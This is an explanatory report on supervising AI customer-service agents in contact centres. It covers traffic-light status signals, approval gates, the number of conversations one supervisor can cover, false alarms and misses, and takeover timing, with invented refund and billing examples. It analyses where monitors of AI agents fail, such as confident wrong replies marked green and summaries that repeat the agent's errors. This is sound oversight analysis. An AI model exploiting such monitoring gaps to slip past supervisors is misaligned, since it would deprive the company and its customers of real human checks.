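# Traffic-light oversight of AI customer conversations: how signals are set and how many one person can supervise

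## How AI customer conversations are supervised

A contact centre is the department, or the outside firm, that answers a company's customers by phone, chat, email and other channels. The older name, call centre, dates from when nearly all of this work came in by phone. Much of the work is routine, such as answering questions about deliveries, double charges and refunds. In the United States, customer service representatives held just under 3 million jobs in 2022 and earned a median wage of $19.08 an hour in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*.

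Companies now give part of this work to AI agents, software that converses with customers and can carry out tasks, such as refunds, in the company's systems. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Alibaba built in 2024 for Taobao, its online marketplace. A large language model interprets each customer message, picks the next step and carries it out, until the matter is closed or a person steps in. A phone version adds speech recognition and a synthetic voice. In an example from Hindustan Times' *Conversational AI’s comprehension of customer context is transforming modern contact centres*, a bank customer is angry to find an annual charge on a card that the bank had sold her as free for life. The AI agent looks through her past transactions and then acts on its own. Phone menus and scripted chatbots could only follow the path their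 designers had laid down, so their failures rarely did more than waste people's time. An AI agent that misreads a case can pay out money or wrongly refuse it, which is why companies want a person watching.

### Supervision before AI agents

Contact centres have always supervised their human workers, mostly by sampling. COPC's *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022), a consultancy's survey of more than 900 executives, found that 95% of organisations reviewed recordings. About half had a reviewer sit beside the worker, and about half listened remotely to live calls. Most organisations (63%) picked the conversations at random.

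The tools for supervising live calls have been much the same for years. 8x8's *Monitor agents*, a phone-system vendor's help page, says that a supervisor can listen, whisper advice to the worker, or barge in and speak to the customer. In the system that Google Cloud's *Monitoring Live Calls and Chats* describes, the worker does not know that anyone is listening. AWS's *Amazon Connect now allows contact center managers to join ongoing chats* (2024) announced similar tools for chat, which let managers read a live conversation, join it and remove the worker. Managers could also set a rule to alert them when the customer's sentiment score dropped, a forerunner of the coloured marks now on sale.

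McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* puts manual review at less than 5% of conversations. In a worked example from CustomerThink's *Can Your Quality Assurance Team Really Monitor 100% of Calls?*, reviewers check six calls a month, or 0.6% of the volume, and spend thirty minutes on each. That percentage implies about a thousand calls a month, roughly what one busy worker can take. Reviewing all of them would take 500 hours, so about three people would have to work full time to check one worker's calls.

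Supervisors did not have those hours. *What the Frontline Supervisor Survey Says*, an older trade survey from Contact Center Pipeline, found that the typical supervisor had 15 workers. Of the supervisors who answered, 28% checked no calls, and the 18% who checked eleven or more per worker each month spent about 30 hours a month doing so. COPC's ratio for outsourced centres is similar, at 16 workers per team leader, with about two quality staff for every hundred workers.

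All this checking was aimed at the worker. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) surveyed about 2,100 unionised American call-centre workers. Of these, 98% said their employer recorded their calls, 40% said someone listened to their calls at least once a week, and 69% thought the monitoring was used mainly for discipline. (Only about 5% of the workforce answered, so unhappy workers may be over-represented.) Reviewers scored recordings after the customer had hung up, so a score could improve the worker's later calls but not the recorded one. Live supervision of an AI agent has the more ambitious aim of changing the conversation while it is happening.

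### Three jobs under one name

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for this, and it covers three quite different jobs.

Watching live means following conversations as the AI agent handles them and stepping in only if something looks wrong. In this report, the supervisor is whoever is responsible for doing this, whatever their job title. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) calls this arrangement "human on the loop" and describes a pure form in which only the supervisor's own judgement starts an intervention. In other systems, software shares the monitoring. Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* describes software that monitors the AI agent and passes conversations to human supervisors for review. At Alibaba, an algorithm flagged chats at risk, and supervisors could also step in unprompted. An escalation is the point at which a conversation passes to a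 person or is flagged for possible transfer to one.

Taking over means a person replaces the AI agent in the live conversation. At Alibaba, a supervisor who took over a chat also had to finish it.

When approval is required, the AI agent prepares a reply or an action, then waits for a person to accept or reject it before going ahead. LiveKit's *Human in the loop voice agents* calls this "gated execution" and applies it to phone calls.

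When the supervisor is not looking, a refund that needs approval waits, but one that is only being watched live goes out. A buyer cannot tell from the label "human in the loop" which kind of supervision is on offer. Fin's *What Is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary page from a company that sells an AI agent, reserves the phrase for approving and similar pauses, while Wang and colleagues use it for watching and taking over. A company that advertises a human in the loop may therefore have someone who must approve every large refund, or someone watching forty chats on a screen. Some have both. Smart Customer Service's *GetVocal Introduces Control Center* reports on a product that gives the same staff all three jobs, and Fin says that most working systems mix levels of oversight according to the type of action.

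### One refund, handled three ways

In an invented example, a customer buys two kettles at $60 each and one arrives cracked. She writes in to ask for her money back. The AI agent finds the order, misreads her request, and prepares a $120 refund for both kettles.

In the Alibaba chats that Wang and colleagues studied, most of which human workers handled themselves, a chat lasted 462 seconds on average and ran to about 14 messages and 202 words. The worker was active in it for an average of 248 seconds and spent the rest elsewhere, often with other customers.

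A supervisor watching the kettle chat has only 202 words to read, which takes about 50 seconds at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute. But that reading is spread over nearly eight minutes, and the supervisor can prevent the mistaken payment only between the moment the AI agent decides on $120 and the moment it pays. If the agent does both in one step, even a perfectly attentive supervisor can't stop the payment.

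If the supervisor spots the wrong amount in time and takes over, she has to read back through the chat, correct the amount, explain the correction, and close the chat. A worker who handles a whole chat needs about four minutes of active time. Taking over halfway saves some of that time but adds the reading, so a reasonable guess is two to four minutes. Her other conversations go mostly unwatched while she does this.

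When approval is required, the AI agent stops and sends the supervisor a request to refund $120, with the order number and the reason, damaged on arrival. If she opens the chat, she finds the words "one of them is cracked" and rejects the request. This takes perhaps half a minute to a minute, while the customer waits. If she reads only the request, it takes her five seconds and nothing looks wrong, because $120 is what the whole order cost.

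### Why one supervisor has to cover many

The business case for AI agents depends on how many conversations each supervisor covers. At the American median wage, 462 seconds of one person's undivided time cost $2.45. The 248 active seconds of a worker who simply answers the customer cost $1.31. So a company that gave every AI-handled chat its own watcher would pay nearly twice as much in wages as it would with no AI agent at all, and it would still have the software to pay for. With four chats per supervisor the cost of watching drops to about 61 cents a chat, and with twelve to about 20 cents. (The wages are American and the chat lengths Chinese, so only the proportions mean anything, and the sum leaves out the time that takeovers need.)

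On these figures, the company breaks even at about two chats per supervisor. The number may be nearer three, since Wang and colleagues found that workers had an average of 3.14 chats open when a new one began. Human workers already answer several chats at once, so supervising several is less of a leap than a vendor may suggest. Phone workers take one call at a time, so a supervisor starts to save money with the second call.

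Supervisors also have duties besides monitoring AI conversations. Salesforce's *3 AI-Supported Ways to Turn Contact Center Supervisors Into Indispensable Leaders* describes a supervisor who oversees both AI agents and human workers, coaches the workers, and must step in immediately when an AI agent mishandles a case. Salesforce sells the dashboard for this work, so it has reason to make the job sound both vital and manageable, but the list of duties is plausible.

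### Text and voice

A supervisor can read eight minutes of chat in under one minute, because text stays on the screen and can be skimmed or returned to later. Speech arrives at the speaker's pace, and nobody can follow two calls by ear at the same time. The older tools reflect this limit. Webex's *Monitor agents on a call* says that supervisors can monitor only one worker at a time. AWS's *Monitor conversations* states that there is no limit to the number of conversations monitored "in an instance", but an instance is a company's whole installation, with all of its supervisors, so the statement doesn't apply to how many conversations one person can follow.

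A supervisor can skim a live transcript of a call, but speech recognition makes mistakes and a transcript loses most of the tone of voice, which is often the first sign that a caller is losing patience. Taking over is also harder on the phone, because a caller hears the silence, while someone in a chat is used to short waits (the average reply at Alibaba took about 15 seconds). This may be why Sanas, a speech AI company, sets its limit at four live calls per supervisor (Foroudian, 2026, *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers*).

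This is less of a problem for approval requests, because they can appear as text whatever the channel. The supervisor of a phone call can approve a refund without hearing any of the call, but she is then relying on the AI agent's own account of it. If the software mistook the caller's "one" for "two", the request will contain the same error, and nothing on the screen will reveal it.

### Flags, errors and rubber stamps

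Nobody can read dozens of chats at once, so software has to point the supervisor to the few that need her. It usually does this with a status signal, a coloured mark on each live conversation. The software can flag a conversation that is fine (a false alarm) or fail to flag one that is going wrong (a miss). False alarms lower precision, the share of flags that are right, and misses lower recall, the share of failing conversations that the software flags.

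Suppose that ten out of 100 conversations are failing, and that the software flags twelve, eight of them correctly. That makes four false alarms and two misses, a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%. If the same software monitors 1,000 conversations of which only ten are failing, then at the same error rates it still finds eight of the ten but also flags about 44 healthy ones, and precision falls to 15%. The software is no worse, but failures are rarer, so a larger share of its flags are false alarms. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who does not know how common failures were in the test. Misses hurt customers directly, while false alarms take up the supervisor's time and, after enough of them, probably make her less willing to check flagged conversations.

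Rubber-stamping, the human counterpart, means approving or passing the AI agent's work without an independent check that could have changed the result. The five-second approval of the kettle refund is an example. Fin warns that people who review hundreds of proposals a day start to do this, and advises companies to require approval for fewer actions. It gives no data for the warning, and the advice serves its interests as a seller of automation, though it may well be right. A high approval rate doesn't show whether supervisors are rubber-stamping, because if the AI agent is right 99 times in 100, a careful reviewer will also accept 99 requests in 100. A company could test for it by inserting some wrong requests and counting how many its supervisors reject.

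By the same definition, a supervisor who leaves a green conversation unopened has passed the AI agent's work without checking it. She has to do this, because one person can't cover so many conversations any other way. Exotel's *Human in the Loop, Not Out of the Loop*, a vendor's page, describes a contact centre in which a person is always available to monitor, guide and override the AI agent in real time. With dozens of conversations on her screen, that person could read only a small part of them. What must be true for one person to supervise dozens of conversations and still change how they turn out?

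## Exotel's green, orange and red scheme

Exotel says one person can supervise dozens of conversations if software shows her which ones require her attention. The company sells contact-centre software and has its strongest base in India. It handles more than 25 billion customer interactions a year, 4 billion of them led by AI, according to CNBC-TV18's *Human-assisted AI is the future of CX, says Exotel co-founder* (2025). It calls this kind of supervision the Agent-Monitored Contact Center, where "agent" means the human supervisor, not the AI. The fullest account, which defines the colours, is a marketing page that Exotel published in March 2026 for companies choosing a supplier.

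### What each colour means

Green means that the AI agent is working within its capability, the customer's mood is neutral or positive, and the software has detected no sign of risk. Orange means that the customer's mood may be getting worse, the AI agent's confidence in its latest reply fell below a threshold, or the conversation has come close to a sensitive topic. The supervisor should then pay attention and be ready to step in. Red means that the customer is clearly frustrated or has asked for a human, the AI agent has attempted a reply outside the scope in which it is confident, or the conversation has reached a point where compliance rules apply. Exotel recommends that the supervisor step in at red.

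Exotel also names policy rules and complexity as reasons to involve a person. Sharma (2026) explains both in *The Art of the Handoff*, a companion article by the same Exotel marketer. Fixed policy rules always send a high-value account change or a complaint from a vulnerable customer to a human, regardless of the AI agent's assessment. A conversation counts as complex if it has branched into several topics, run past a certain length, or included several failed attempts at a solution. Complexity does not appear in any of the three colour definitions, so it is unclear whether a complex conversation turns orange, red or neither.

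The colours rely on software that keeps a running summary of each conversation and tracks the customer's purpose and mood. Exotel says the software detects mood continuously from voice and text. The supervisor can see all this at a glance instead of starting from a raw transcript.

Green means only that the software has found nothing wrong. If the AI agent is confident but mistaken and the customer is content, every reading is fine. The $120 refund for one cracked kettle would probably be green, since the customer has no reason to complain about getting too much money. Exotel's own list of dangers begins with AI replies that sound confident but are false. Sentiment and confidence readings are poorly suited to catching those replies, so catching them depends on the rules about topics and amounts.

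### What the manual adds

Exotel's public documentation doesn't give the thresholds for the colours or how often they update. Exotel's *Harmony CX Platform* (2026), a guide to the wider product, covers monitoring AI agents in one short promotional paragraph. The most detailed manual is Exotel's *Monitored Bots*, which describes a simpler screen than the one on the sales page. Each live conversation has a card with a sentiment tag that reads positive, neutral or negative. When the customer's mood drops sharply, the tag turns red and the card shows an alert that the customer is frustrated. The software also raises an alert when the AI agent gets stuck repeating itself. The manual doesn't mention orange, the AI agent's confidence or approval requests. It may be out of date, or the sales page may describe features that haven't been released yet.

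The red signal in the manual also comes late. In the manual's example of a red conversation, the customer has already said "i will sue you", although Exotel's sales page promises software that anticipates trouble. The supervisor must then press a button marked "barge", which disconnects the AI agent and leaves the supervisor alone with the customer. In older call-centre tools, "barge" instead means joining a call.

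Other vendors do publish numbers of this kind, at least for simpler screens. Google Cloud's *Agent monitoring page*, which shows what human workers are doing, turns a field yellow when a worker has spent more than 30 minutes in one status and red after 60. Time is much easier to measure than mood, which may explain why Google can give exact thresholds. Google Cloud's *Agent monitoring dashboard* refreshes every 60 seconds by default. In the Alibaba chats a new message came about every 33 seconds, so a supervisor watching live on a screen that refreshed once a minute could be nearly two messages behind.

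### Triggers, approvals and phases

Companies can set the triggers separately for each type of conversation. In Exotel's examples, a routine product question might escalate only if the customer asks for a human. A billing dispute might escalate if sentiment falls below a threshold or if the AI agent proposes a refund above a certain amount. In healthcare triage, a person might have to approve any specific medical guidance before the patient receives it. For an important business customer, the rule might be that someone always watches the conversation.

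Exotel does not state whether the colours follow the same settings. If they do, green means something different in each queue. For a product question, green would mean only that the customer has not asked for a person, and the customer might still be furious. For a billing dispute, it would also mean that the software has detected no anger and that no large refund is pending. A supervisor with both kinds of conversation on one screen would have to remember what green means for each.

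Approval requests are for the highest-stakes cases, and the supervisor can edit or approve the AI agent's draft. Exotel recommends that banks use them before any action on a customer's account. It says approval adds "seconds, not minutes" but gives no measurements. That is credible when the supervisor is free and the request is simple. If she has just taken over another chat, the customer waits until she has finished, which takes two to four minutes on the earlier estimate.

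Exotel expects supervision to thin out over time, in four phases:

1. Full monitoring: supervisors watch every exchange.
2. Selective monitoring: the AI agent handles routine conversations alone, and supervisors watch those that are flagged or high-risk.
3. Approval-based automation: the AI agent does more of the work, and a person approves it at key decision points.
4. Governed autonomy: the AI agent handles proven types of conversation from start to finish, and people look only at exceptions and carry out periodic audits.

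In 2024, SMEStreet reported that Exotel was already presenting the agent-monitored centre as one of three stages in the development of autonomous contact centres.

Exotel says a company will know from its data when to move to the next phase, but it names no error rate that would justify the move. In the first phase a supervisor sees every conversation, including those the software wrongly marked green. From the second phase on, hardly anyone opens a green conversation, so the errors in them stop showing up in the data. Sharma imagines an AI agent that escalates 35% of conversations in its first month, 20% by the sixth and 12% by the twelfth, because it has learned from the people who took over. The rate would also fall if the software had become worse at noticing trouble. A company can tell the difference only by checking a random sample of green conversations, and it would need to start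 in the second phase, well before the audits that Exotel lists in the fourth.

### A billing dispute, turn by turn

Exotel defines its colours in words, which a computer can't apply without numerical thresholds. As an illustration, the table below turns the definitions into explicit rules for billing disputes. The inputs are Exotel's, but the thresholds and the colours for complexity are invented.

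| Input | Green | Orange | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment (−1 to +1) | −0.2 or higher | between −0.2 and −0.6 | −0.6 or lower |
| AI agent's confidence in its latest reply (0 to 1) | 0.80 or higher | 0.60 to 0.79 | below 0.60 |
| Topic | ordinary billing | close to a sensitive matter, such as credit records | formal complaint or required disclosure |
| Policy rule on refunds | no refund, or up to $40 | not used | above $40 |
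| Complexity (failed attempts at a solution) | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| Request for a human | no | not used | yes |

Suppose a mobile phone customer writes in about a bill that is $44 higher than usual. The software recalculates after each turn, which is one message from her and one reply from the AI agent.

In turn 1, the AI agent tells her that she used her phone abroad. Its confidence is 0.92 and she is still calm, so the conversation is green. The answer is wrong because she lives near a border and her phone picked up a foreign mast. In turn 2, she protests that she has not left the country. Sentiment falls to −0.4, which turns the sentiment input orange. In turn 3, the AI agent apologises and asks for the dates, and sentiment recovers to −0.1. In turn 4, it suggests that someone else may have used the phone, but its confidence is only 0.71.

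She rejects this in turn 5 and asks whether refusing to pay would harm her credit record. The topic is now close to a sensitive one, and the AI agent has failed twice. In turn 6 the agent finds the real cause and proposes to refund the $44, which is above the $40 limit, so the policy rule turns red. The supervisor approves the refund. In turn 7 the customer learns that the money will take ten days to arrive, but the bill is due on Friday, and sentiment drops to −0.5. In turn 8 sentiment reaches −0.7 and she asks for a human.

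These six readings come from separate inputs, but the supervisor sees one colour. Exotel does not explain how the software turns the readings into that colour. There are at least three plausible ways.

The simplest method uses the worst input, so a single red makes the conversation red. Another averages the inputs, counting green as 0, orange as 1 and red as 2. An average below 0.5 is green, and 1.5 or more is red. A mixed method lets topic, refund and request set the colour directly, because rules govern them. It averages only sentiment, confidence and complexity, and shows the worse of the two results.

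| Turn | Inputs that are not green | Worst input wins | Average of all six | Mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | green | green | green |
| 2 | sentiment (orange) | orange | green | green |
| 3 | none | green | green | green |
| 4 | confidence (orange) | orange | green | green |
| 5 | topic and complexity (orange) | orange | green | orange |
| 6 | refund (red), complexity (orange) | red | orange | red |
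| 7 | sentiment and complexity (orange) | orange | green | orange |
| 8 | request and sentiment (red), complexity (orange) | red | orange | red |

The supervisor's work differs across the three columns, although the conversation is the same. When the worst input determines the signal, she gets her first signal in turn 2, soon enough to correct the mistake about foreign travel. With the mixed method she gets it in turn 5. With the plain average the conversation never turns red, even when an angry customer asks for a human, because the calm inputs offset the alarming ones. A vendor would presumably give such a request more weight, but any average has this weakness to some degree.

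Letting the worst input set the signal also increases false alarms. Suppose that each of the six inputs wrongly leaves green in 2% of healthy conversations, independently of the others. At least one input would then do so in 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, of healthy conversations, and every input a vendor adds would raise that share. Sharma calls policy rules "hard rules", which suggests that Exotel lets at least those override everything else. How it combines sentiment with confidence is unclear.

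### What else the definitions leave open

In turn 3 the conversation went back to green by itself. It is unclear from the colour definitions whether that can happen in Exotel's product, or whether a red can also go back to green by itself. This depends partly on the input, because a mood can recover and a topic can pass, but the number of failed attempts only goes up. If the worst input sets the colour, this dispute cannot return to green after turn 5.

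A vendor could also make a colour stay until a person clears it. Exotel describes one such case, in which an explanation of insurance coverage stays orange until a human confirms that it is accurate. If this rule applied to every conversation, the supervisor's screen would fill with conversations that had already recovered. Without it, a conversation can turn red and recover without the supervisor knowing, because she was busy elsewhere.

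Confidence is the vaguest of the inputs. The software might ask the language model to rate its own reply, calculate a score from the probabilities of the words it chose, or have another model grade the answer. A threshold of 0.80 would mean something different in each case. It also matters what the AI agent is confident about. In turn 1, it could be confident and correct that the bill contained a charge for use abroad, but still be wrong that the customer had travelled.

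It is also unclear what happens when a customer asks for a human. Sharma says that the AI agent hands the customer over at once, but the traffic-light screen shows the same request as a red flag for the supervisor's attention. If the handover is automatic, the flag only keeps the supervisor informed; otherwise, the customer who asked for a person in turn 8 waits until the supervisor notices.

### The case for the design

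Despite these gaps, it still makes sense to direct supervisors' limited attention to the riskiest conversations. In the earlier example of 100 conversations, a supervisor with time to open twelve will find eight failing conversations if she opens the flagged ones, but about one if she picks at random, as most contact centres do with recordings.

Without Exotel's scheme, many companies would realistically have no supervisor at all, rather than a more attentive one. Exotel says that in most current deployments nobody notices an AI agent's mistake until a customer complains. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. Another Exotel post lists failures that ordinary systems don't flag: the AI agent repeats that it did not understand until the customer gives up, it treats a serious dispute as a routine question, or the customer just leaves. Having people watch every conversation would be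 too expensive. Even at two minutes each, Exotel's 4 billion AI-led interactions a year would keep about 67,000 people busy full time if each person watched one at a time.

The strongest parts of the design depend least on reading moods. The software has the exact refund amount, so a rule that holds every refund above $40 for approval will work even if the customer is delighted and the AI agent's confidence is high. The overview in Exotel's *Monitored Bots* manual also describes a sensible limit on overload. When all supervisors have as many conversations as the company allows, new ones go to a queue for human workers or, outside business hours, end with the offer of a callback. If a company keeps this setting, it cannot add AI conversations without assigning someone to watch them.

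### The claim of dozens

Exotel says on its page that one person can oversee dozens of AI conversations, but it cites no trial, error rate or customer staffing figures. It does not say whether the conversations are calls or chats. The post about silent failures goes further and claims, again without data, that a 100-seat contact centre could run with a fraction of the usual headcount, often with happier customers.

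Exotel is more careful elsewhere. Its product page, Exotel Harmony Platform, says only that one person can supervise "multiple" AI-led conversations. According to the manual, the buyer limits how many conversations one supervisor can have at once, using a setting called "attention span". The manual explains that a higher limit saves money while a lower one allows deeper focus on each conversation, and it recommends the lower one for high-stakes queues. The sales page does not mention this trade-off. Another setting keeps part of the supervisors' capacity free for emergencies.

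For regulated industries, Exotel advises that supervisors watch banking conversations about fraud in real time, that a clinician follow any conversation about symptoms, and that a person monitor every insurance claim. Nobody can do that for dozens of conversations at once. The same is true of the first of the four phases, in which supervisors watch every exchange. The claim of "dozens" can therefore apply only to routine conversations, or to AI agents that have already proved reliable.

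The number of conversations on the screen matters less than the number that need help. If a supervisor has 36 conversations and the AI agent escalates 35% of them, as in the first month of Sharma's imagined example, about 13 will need a person before they end. At 12%, about four will. She may well be able to handle four if they come one after another, but probably not 13, since each takeover occupies her for minutes. The manual does not explain who watches her other conversations in the meantime.

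## What supervisors see and can do in other products

Sanas limits each supervisor to four live calls, far fewer than Exotel does. It launched its Supervised AI on 8 October with a press release that promised a human "at the Helm" of every AI customer conversation (Sanas, 2026). The limit comes from Foroudian's article a month later, which doesn't include a reason for it. The product puts a person in command of AI agents on live calls, according to Sanas's company history, which doesn't mention a number. One plausible reason for the limit is that nobody can remember who thirty callers are and what each of them wants. A supervisor with four calls can, so she has less to catch up on when something goes wrong.

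In November Supervised AI was open only to invited companies, and Foroudian reported that wider access would start in December. On 2 December Sanas (2026) announced a new chief revenue officer, who praised the product for keeping "a human in every AI conversation", but the company did not announce a general release.

### What each screen shows

Sanas's product alerts the supervisor when a call needs her. She can listen, send the AI agent private guidance, or take over the call and later hand it back. Alibaba's supervisors could not hand calls back. Doing so could save her several minutes per takeover, but it returns the caller to software that has already failed once. Foroudian adds that every recommendation from the AI cites its source document, which helps a supervisor check whether the AI agent has the refund policy right, but not whether it has understood the caller.

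Cresta, which sells AI software for contact centres, shows human workers' and AI agents' conversations on one screen, the Agent Operations Center (Cresta, 2025). Negative sentiment, a compliance trigger or low confidence can set off an alert, which gives the supervisor some context. In one of Cresta's examples, an airline passenger is getting frustrated while an AI agent rebooks a flight. Cresta says the screen brings forward the conversations that most need attention, but does not mention colours or explain how the screen ranks conversations. The supervisor can tell the AI agent what to do next, send the customer a message through it, or hand the conversation to a person.

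Showing human and AI conversations on one screen saves supervisors from switching between programs, but the same alert can call for different responses. When a customer is angry, an experienced worker may be best left alone, while an AI agent may keep repeating itself unless the supervisor steps in.

GetVocal's Control Center gives the AI agent a larger role in starting interventions. Smart Customer Service reports that the agent can ask a person to validate a sensitive action, ask for guidance on an unusual case, or escalate. Supervisors also see changes in sentiment and signs of operational risk. The product works inside Zendesk, a customer-service program, so staff who already use Zendesk can answer the agent's requests there. GetVocal's chief executive says that most rival tools can automate only the first 5 to 10% of customer journeys, and that his can expand automation across more than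 90% of "use cases". He offers no data, and the two percentages can't be compared directly because one refers to journeys and the other to use cases.

The big advantage of a request from the AI agent over a colour is that the supervisor knows what she has to decide. But an AI agent that is confident and wrong has no reason to ask, so the $120 kettle refund would reach a person only if the company had listed refunds as sensitive.

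The most detailed public manual for a screen of this kind is *AI supervisor*, from UltraCart, a smaller company that makes software for online shops. It documents a phone product in which every live AI call has a card with a green HEALTHY, amber WATCH or red INTERVENE badge. The card also shows the most recent turn and, if the line has gone quiet, the number of seconds since anyone spoke. Opening the card shows the full live transcript. From there the supervisor can listen, take over or "whisper", which means typing an instruction that goes to the AI agent but not to the caller.

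UltraCart says it computes the badge from the rhythm of the turns and the age of the call, though elsewhere it also lists signs such as repeated questions and distress. A call marked HEALTHY, like one marked green in Exotel, can therefore contain a fluent but wrong answer. UltraCart is unusually frank about such limits and tells supervisors to treat the badge as a hint.

Google Cloud's *User guide* to supervising AI agents describes a sparser screen. Software scans all of the AI agent's calls, and the supervisor sees only those it flags. The company chooses whether sentiment, a feature called AI coach, or both trigger a flag. When the supervisor presses a button marked "Transfer to agent", the AI agent tells the caller that it is fetching a person and transfers the call to another phone number rather than to the supervisor.

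| Product | On the screen | Order of conversations | Supervisor's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanas Supervised AI | up to four calls, with alerts | no details | listen, guide the AI agent, take over, hand back |
| Cresta Agent Operations Center | human and AI conversations, alerts with context | greatest need first, method unclear | guide the AI agent, message the customer through it, hand over to a person |
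| GetVocal Control Center | requests from the AI agent, escalations, sentiment shifts, risk signals | no details | approve, instruct, take over |
| UltraCart AI supervisor | all AI calls, with coloured words, latest turn and transcript | by badge, then by length of call | whisper, listen, take over |
| Google Cloud supervisor assist | flagged AI calls only | calls go to available supervisors in turn | transfer to a human worker |

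A supervisor using Google's product sees no green calls, so she has less to watch. But she also can't come across a bad call that the software missed, which makes random checks of unflagged calls more important.

### Whether a supervisor can act on a flag

A colour or score can alert a supervisor to a problem without identifying it. *AI Supervisor Insights*, a help page from the established business-phone company Dialpad, describes a sentiment reading beside each live call, based on positive and negative words. A caller who says "my father died and I need to close his account" uses negative words even if the AI agent is handling the call well, so the supervisor has to open the call to find out whether anything is wrong. She could act almost at once on a flag that read "refund of $120 proposed, customer reported one damaged item at $60".

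Operators of chemical plants and power stations have had this problem for decades. The main American standard for their alarm systems, ISA-18.2, defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. For each alarm, engineers are supposed to record the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the right response and the time available. The kettle refund fits the standard well. The AI agent has counted two broken kettles instead of one, the company will lose $60, and the supervisor should reject the payment before the money goes out. UltraCart's WATCH badge isn't an alarm by the standard's definition, because the only response is to glance at the transcript. A designer who followed the standard would make it much less conspicuous than INTERVENE.

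The standard also treats about six alarms an hour per operator as very likely to be acceptable, and about twelve as the most an operator can manage over a long period. If chats last as long as the Alibaba average, a supervisor with 36 chats on her screen at a time sees about 280 an hour, so she reaches twelve alarms an hour when the software flags just over 4% of them. With four on her screen, she sees about 31 an hour, and the software could flag more than a third before she reached that limit. The comparison is loose because some plant alarms take far longer to deal with than a quick look at a chat, though taking over a chat also takes time.

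A careless threshold could easily use up that allowance. For calls handled by human workers, Google Cloud's *User guide* describes a screen with a transcript and a sentiment score for each thing the customer says, and companies write their own alert rules. A sample rule in the Korean edition, *사용자 가이드*, raises an alert when the score falls below −0.01. Google's sentiment scores run from −1 to +1, so this rule would react to a customer who is just below neutral. Busy administrators may copy the rule even though it is only sample code.

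**Sorting.** UltraCart puts the worst badges first, then sorts by length of call. If longer calls come first, a caller who has been on the line for twelve minutes and turned red five seconds ago appears above one who has been on for three minutes and red for two, even though the second has waited longer for help. Sorting by the time since the flag appeared would fix this. Sorting by the time left to prevent harm would be better still, since a call with a refund going out in twenty seconds should come before both, but the software would need to detect the pending refund. Any order based on urgency also makes cards move as the badges change, so a supervisor can reach for one call and open another. Sorting only by length of call keeps the cards steadier but can leave a new emergency far down the screen.

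Google assigns each call to one supervisor, while UltraCart shows every supervisor the same calls. A colleague's picture appears on an UltraCart call only if that colleague has whispered to the AI agent in the last five minutes. Two supervisors silently reading the same transcript therefore can't tell that the other is there, and each may leave the call to someone else.

**Summaries.** A supervisor needs about 50 seconds to read an average Alibaba chat and about eight to read a 30-word summary. *Copilot for Supervisors*, a help page from the large contact-centre vendor NiCE, describes a button on the live monitoring page that produces an AI-written summary of any conversation in progress. Using summaries is usually worthwhile, but they can repeat the AI agent's mistakes. If the model that misread the kettle customer also writes the summary, it may write that her kettles arrived damaged and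 that she wants a refund. The supervisor then sees a request and a summary that agree but are both wrong.

A separate model would make this less likely, and Google has companies set up a summary generator separately from the AI agent. On the phone, though, both may depend on the same faulty speech recognition. A simpler safeguard is to show the customer's own words under the summary. A supervisor can read "One of them is cracked" in a second or two and know to stop the payment.

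Among people of northern European descent, about one man in twelve and one woman in two hundred have trouble telling some reds and greens apart. At a traffic light they can go by the position of the lamp, but the cards on a supervisor's dashboard have no fixed position. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard for making websites usable by disabled people, require at their most basic level that colour never be the only visual means of conveying information. UltraCart's badges and the sentiment tags in Exotel's manual meet this requirement because each carries a word. A different shape for each level would also work, and would be easier to pick out from the corner of the eye.

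A display that uses words as well as colours can still be confusing. When a supervisor opens a call on UltraCart's screen, a pulsing green dot at the top shows that the call is still live, so a call marked INTERVENE in red can also have a green dot flashing above it.

### One takeover, second by second

In another invented example, a caller wants to change a delivery date. The AI agent asks three times for her order number, which she doesn't have. Three minutes into the call, the badge turns red while the supervisor, who uses a screen like UltraCart's, is reading a different transcript. The figures below are estimates, except UltraCart's figure of "a few seconds" for the AI agent to announce the handover and leave.

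| Step | What the supervisor does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | reaches a stopping point and sees the red card | 8 |
| Read | opens the call and reads the last minute of transcript | 38 |
| Decide | chooses whether to whisper, take over or do nothing | 7 |
| Speak | clicks, waits for the AI agent to leave and greets the caller | 7 |

The total is a minute, during which the AI agent may well ask for the order number again. The supervisor spends more than half of that time reading, even though she reads only a third of the conversation. Three minutes of speech come to about 450 words, which would take nearly two minutes to read in full. UltraCart advises supervisors to listen before they take over and says that 30 seconds is often enough, which would bring the total to a minute and a half. If the AI agent hasn't left after about 14 seconds, the supervisor gets a warning and can force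 it off the line.

A whisper would hardly reach the caller any sooner, because the supervisor still has to notice, read and decide, and then spend perhaps ten seconds typing "find the order by phone number". It would save her time afterwards, since she could return to her other calls instead of arranging the delivery herself. UltraCart says only that the AI agent "may" use a whisper in what it says next, so she should stay long enough to check that the agent does.

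An employer can influence whether a supervisor whispers or takes over. On its product page *Real-time supervision and guidance for your hybrid workforce*, Cresta promises that early action "improves containment", the industry's term for the AI agent finishing conversations without handing them to a person. A supervisor whose bonus depends on containment has a reason to keep whispering when she ought to take over. NiCE measures how often supervisors monitor conversations and what effect their interventions have. The second measure is more useful, because a supervisor can raise the first by opening many conversations without reading them properly.

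Sanas's limit of four calls shortens the first two steps. The supervisor has probably seen the order-number problem developing and needs to read only the last twenty seconds, which takes about 13 seconds instead of 38. Cresta's context should also save reading if it is accurate and specific. She could act on "Caller has no order number, AI agent has asked three times," but if it said only "frustration rising," she would still have to read the transcript.

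GetVocal's approach can reduce the time a supervisor needs to notice a problem, read the conversation and decide what to do. For example, if the AI agent asks whether it may look up the order by phone number, the supervisor can answer in a few seconds. But an AI agent stuck in a loop often doesn't detect the problem, and then the supervisor depends on the sentiment signals, as other supervisors do.

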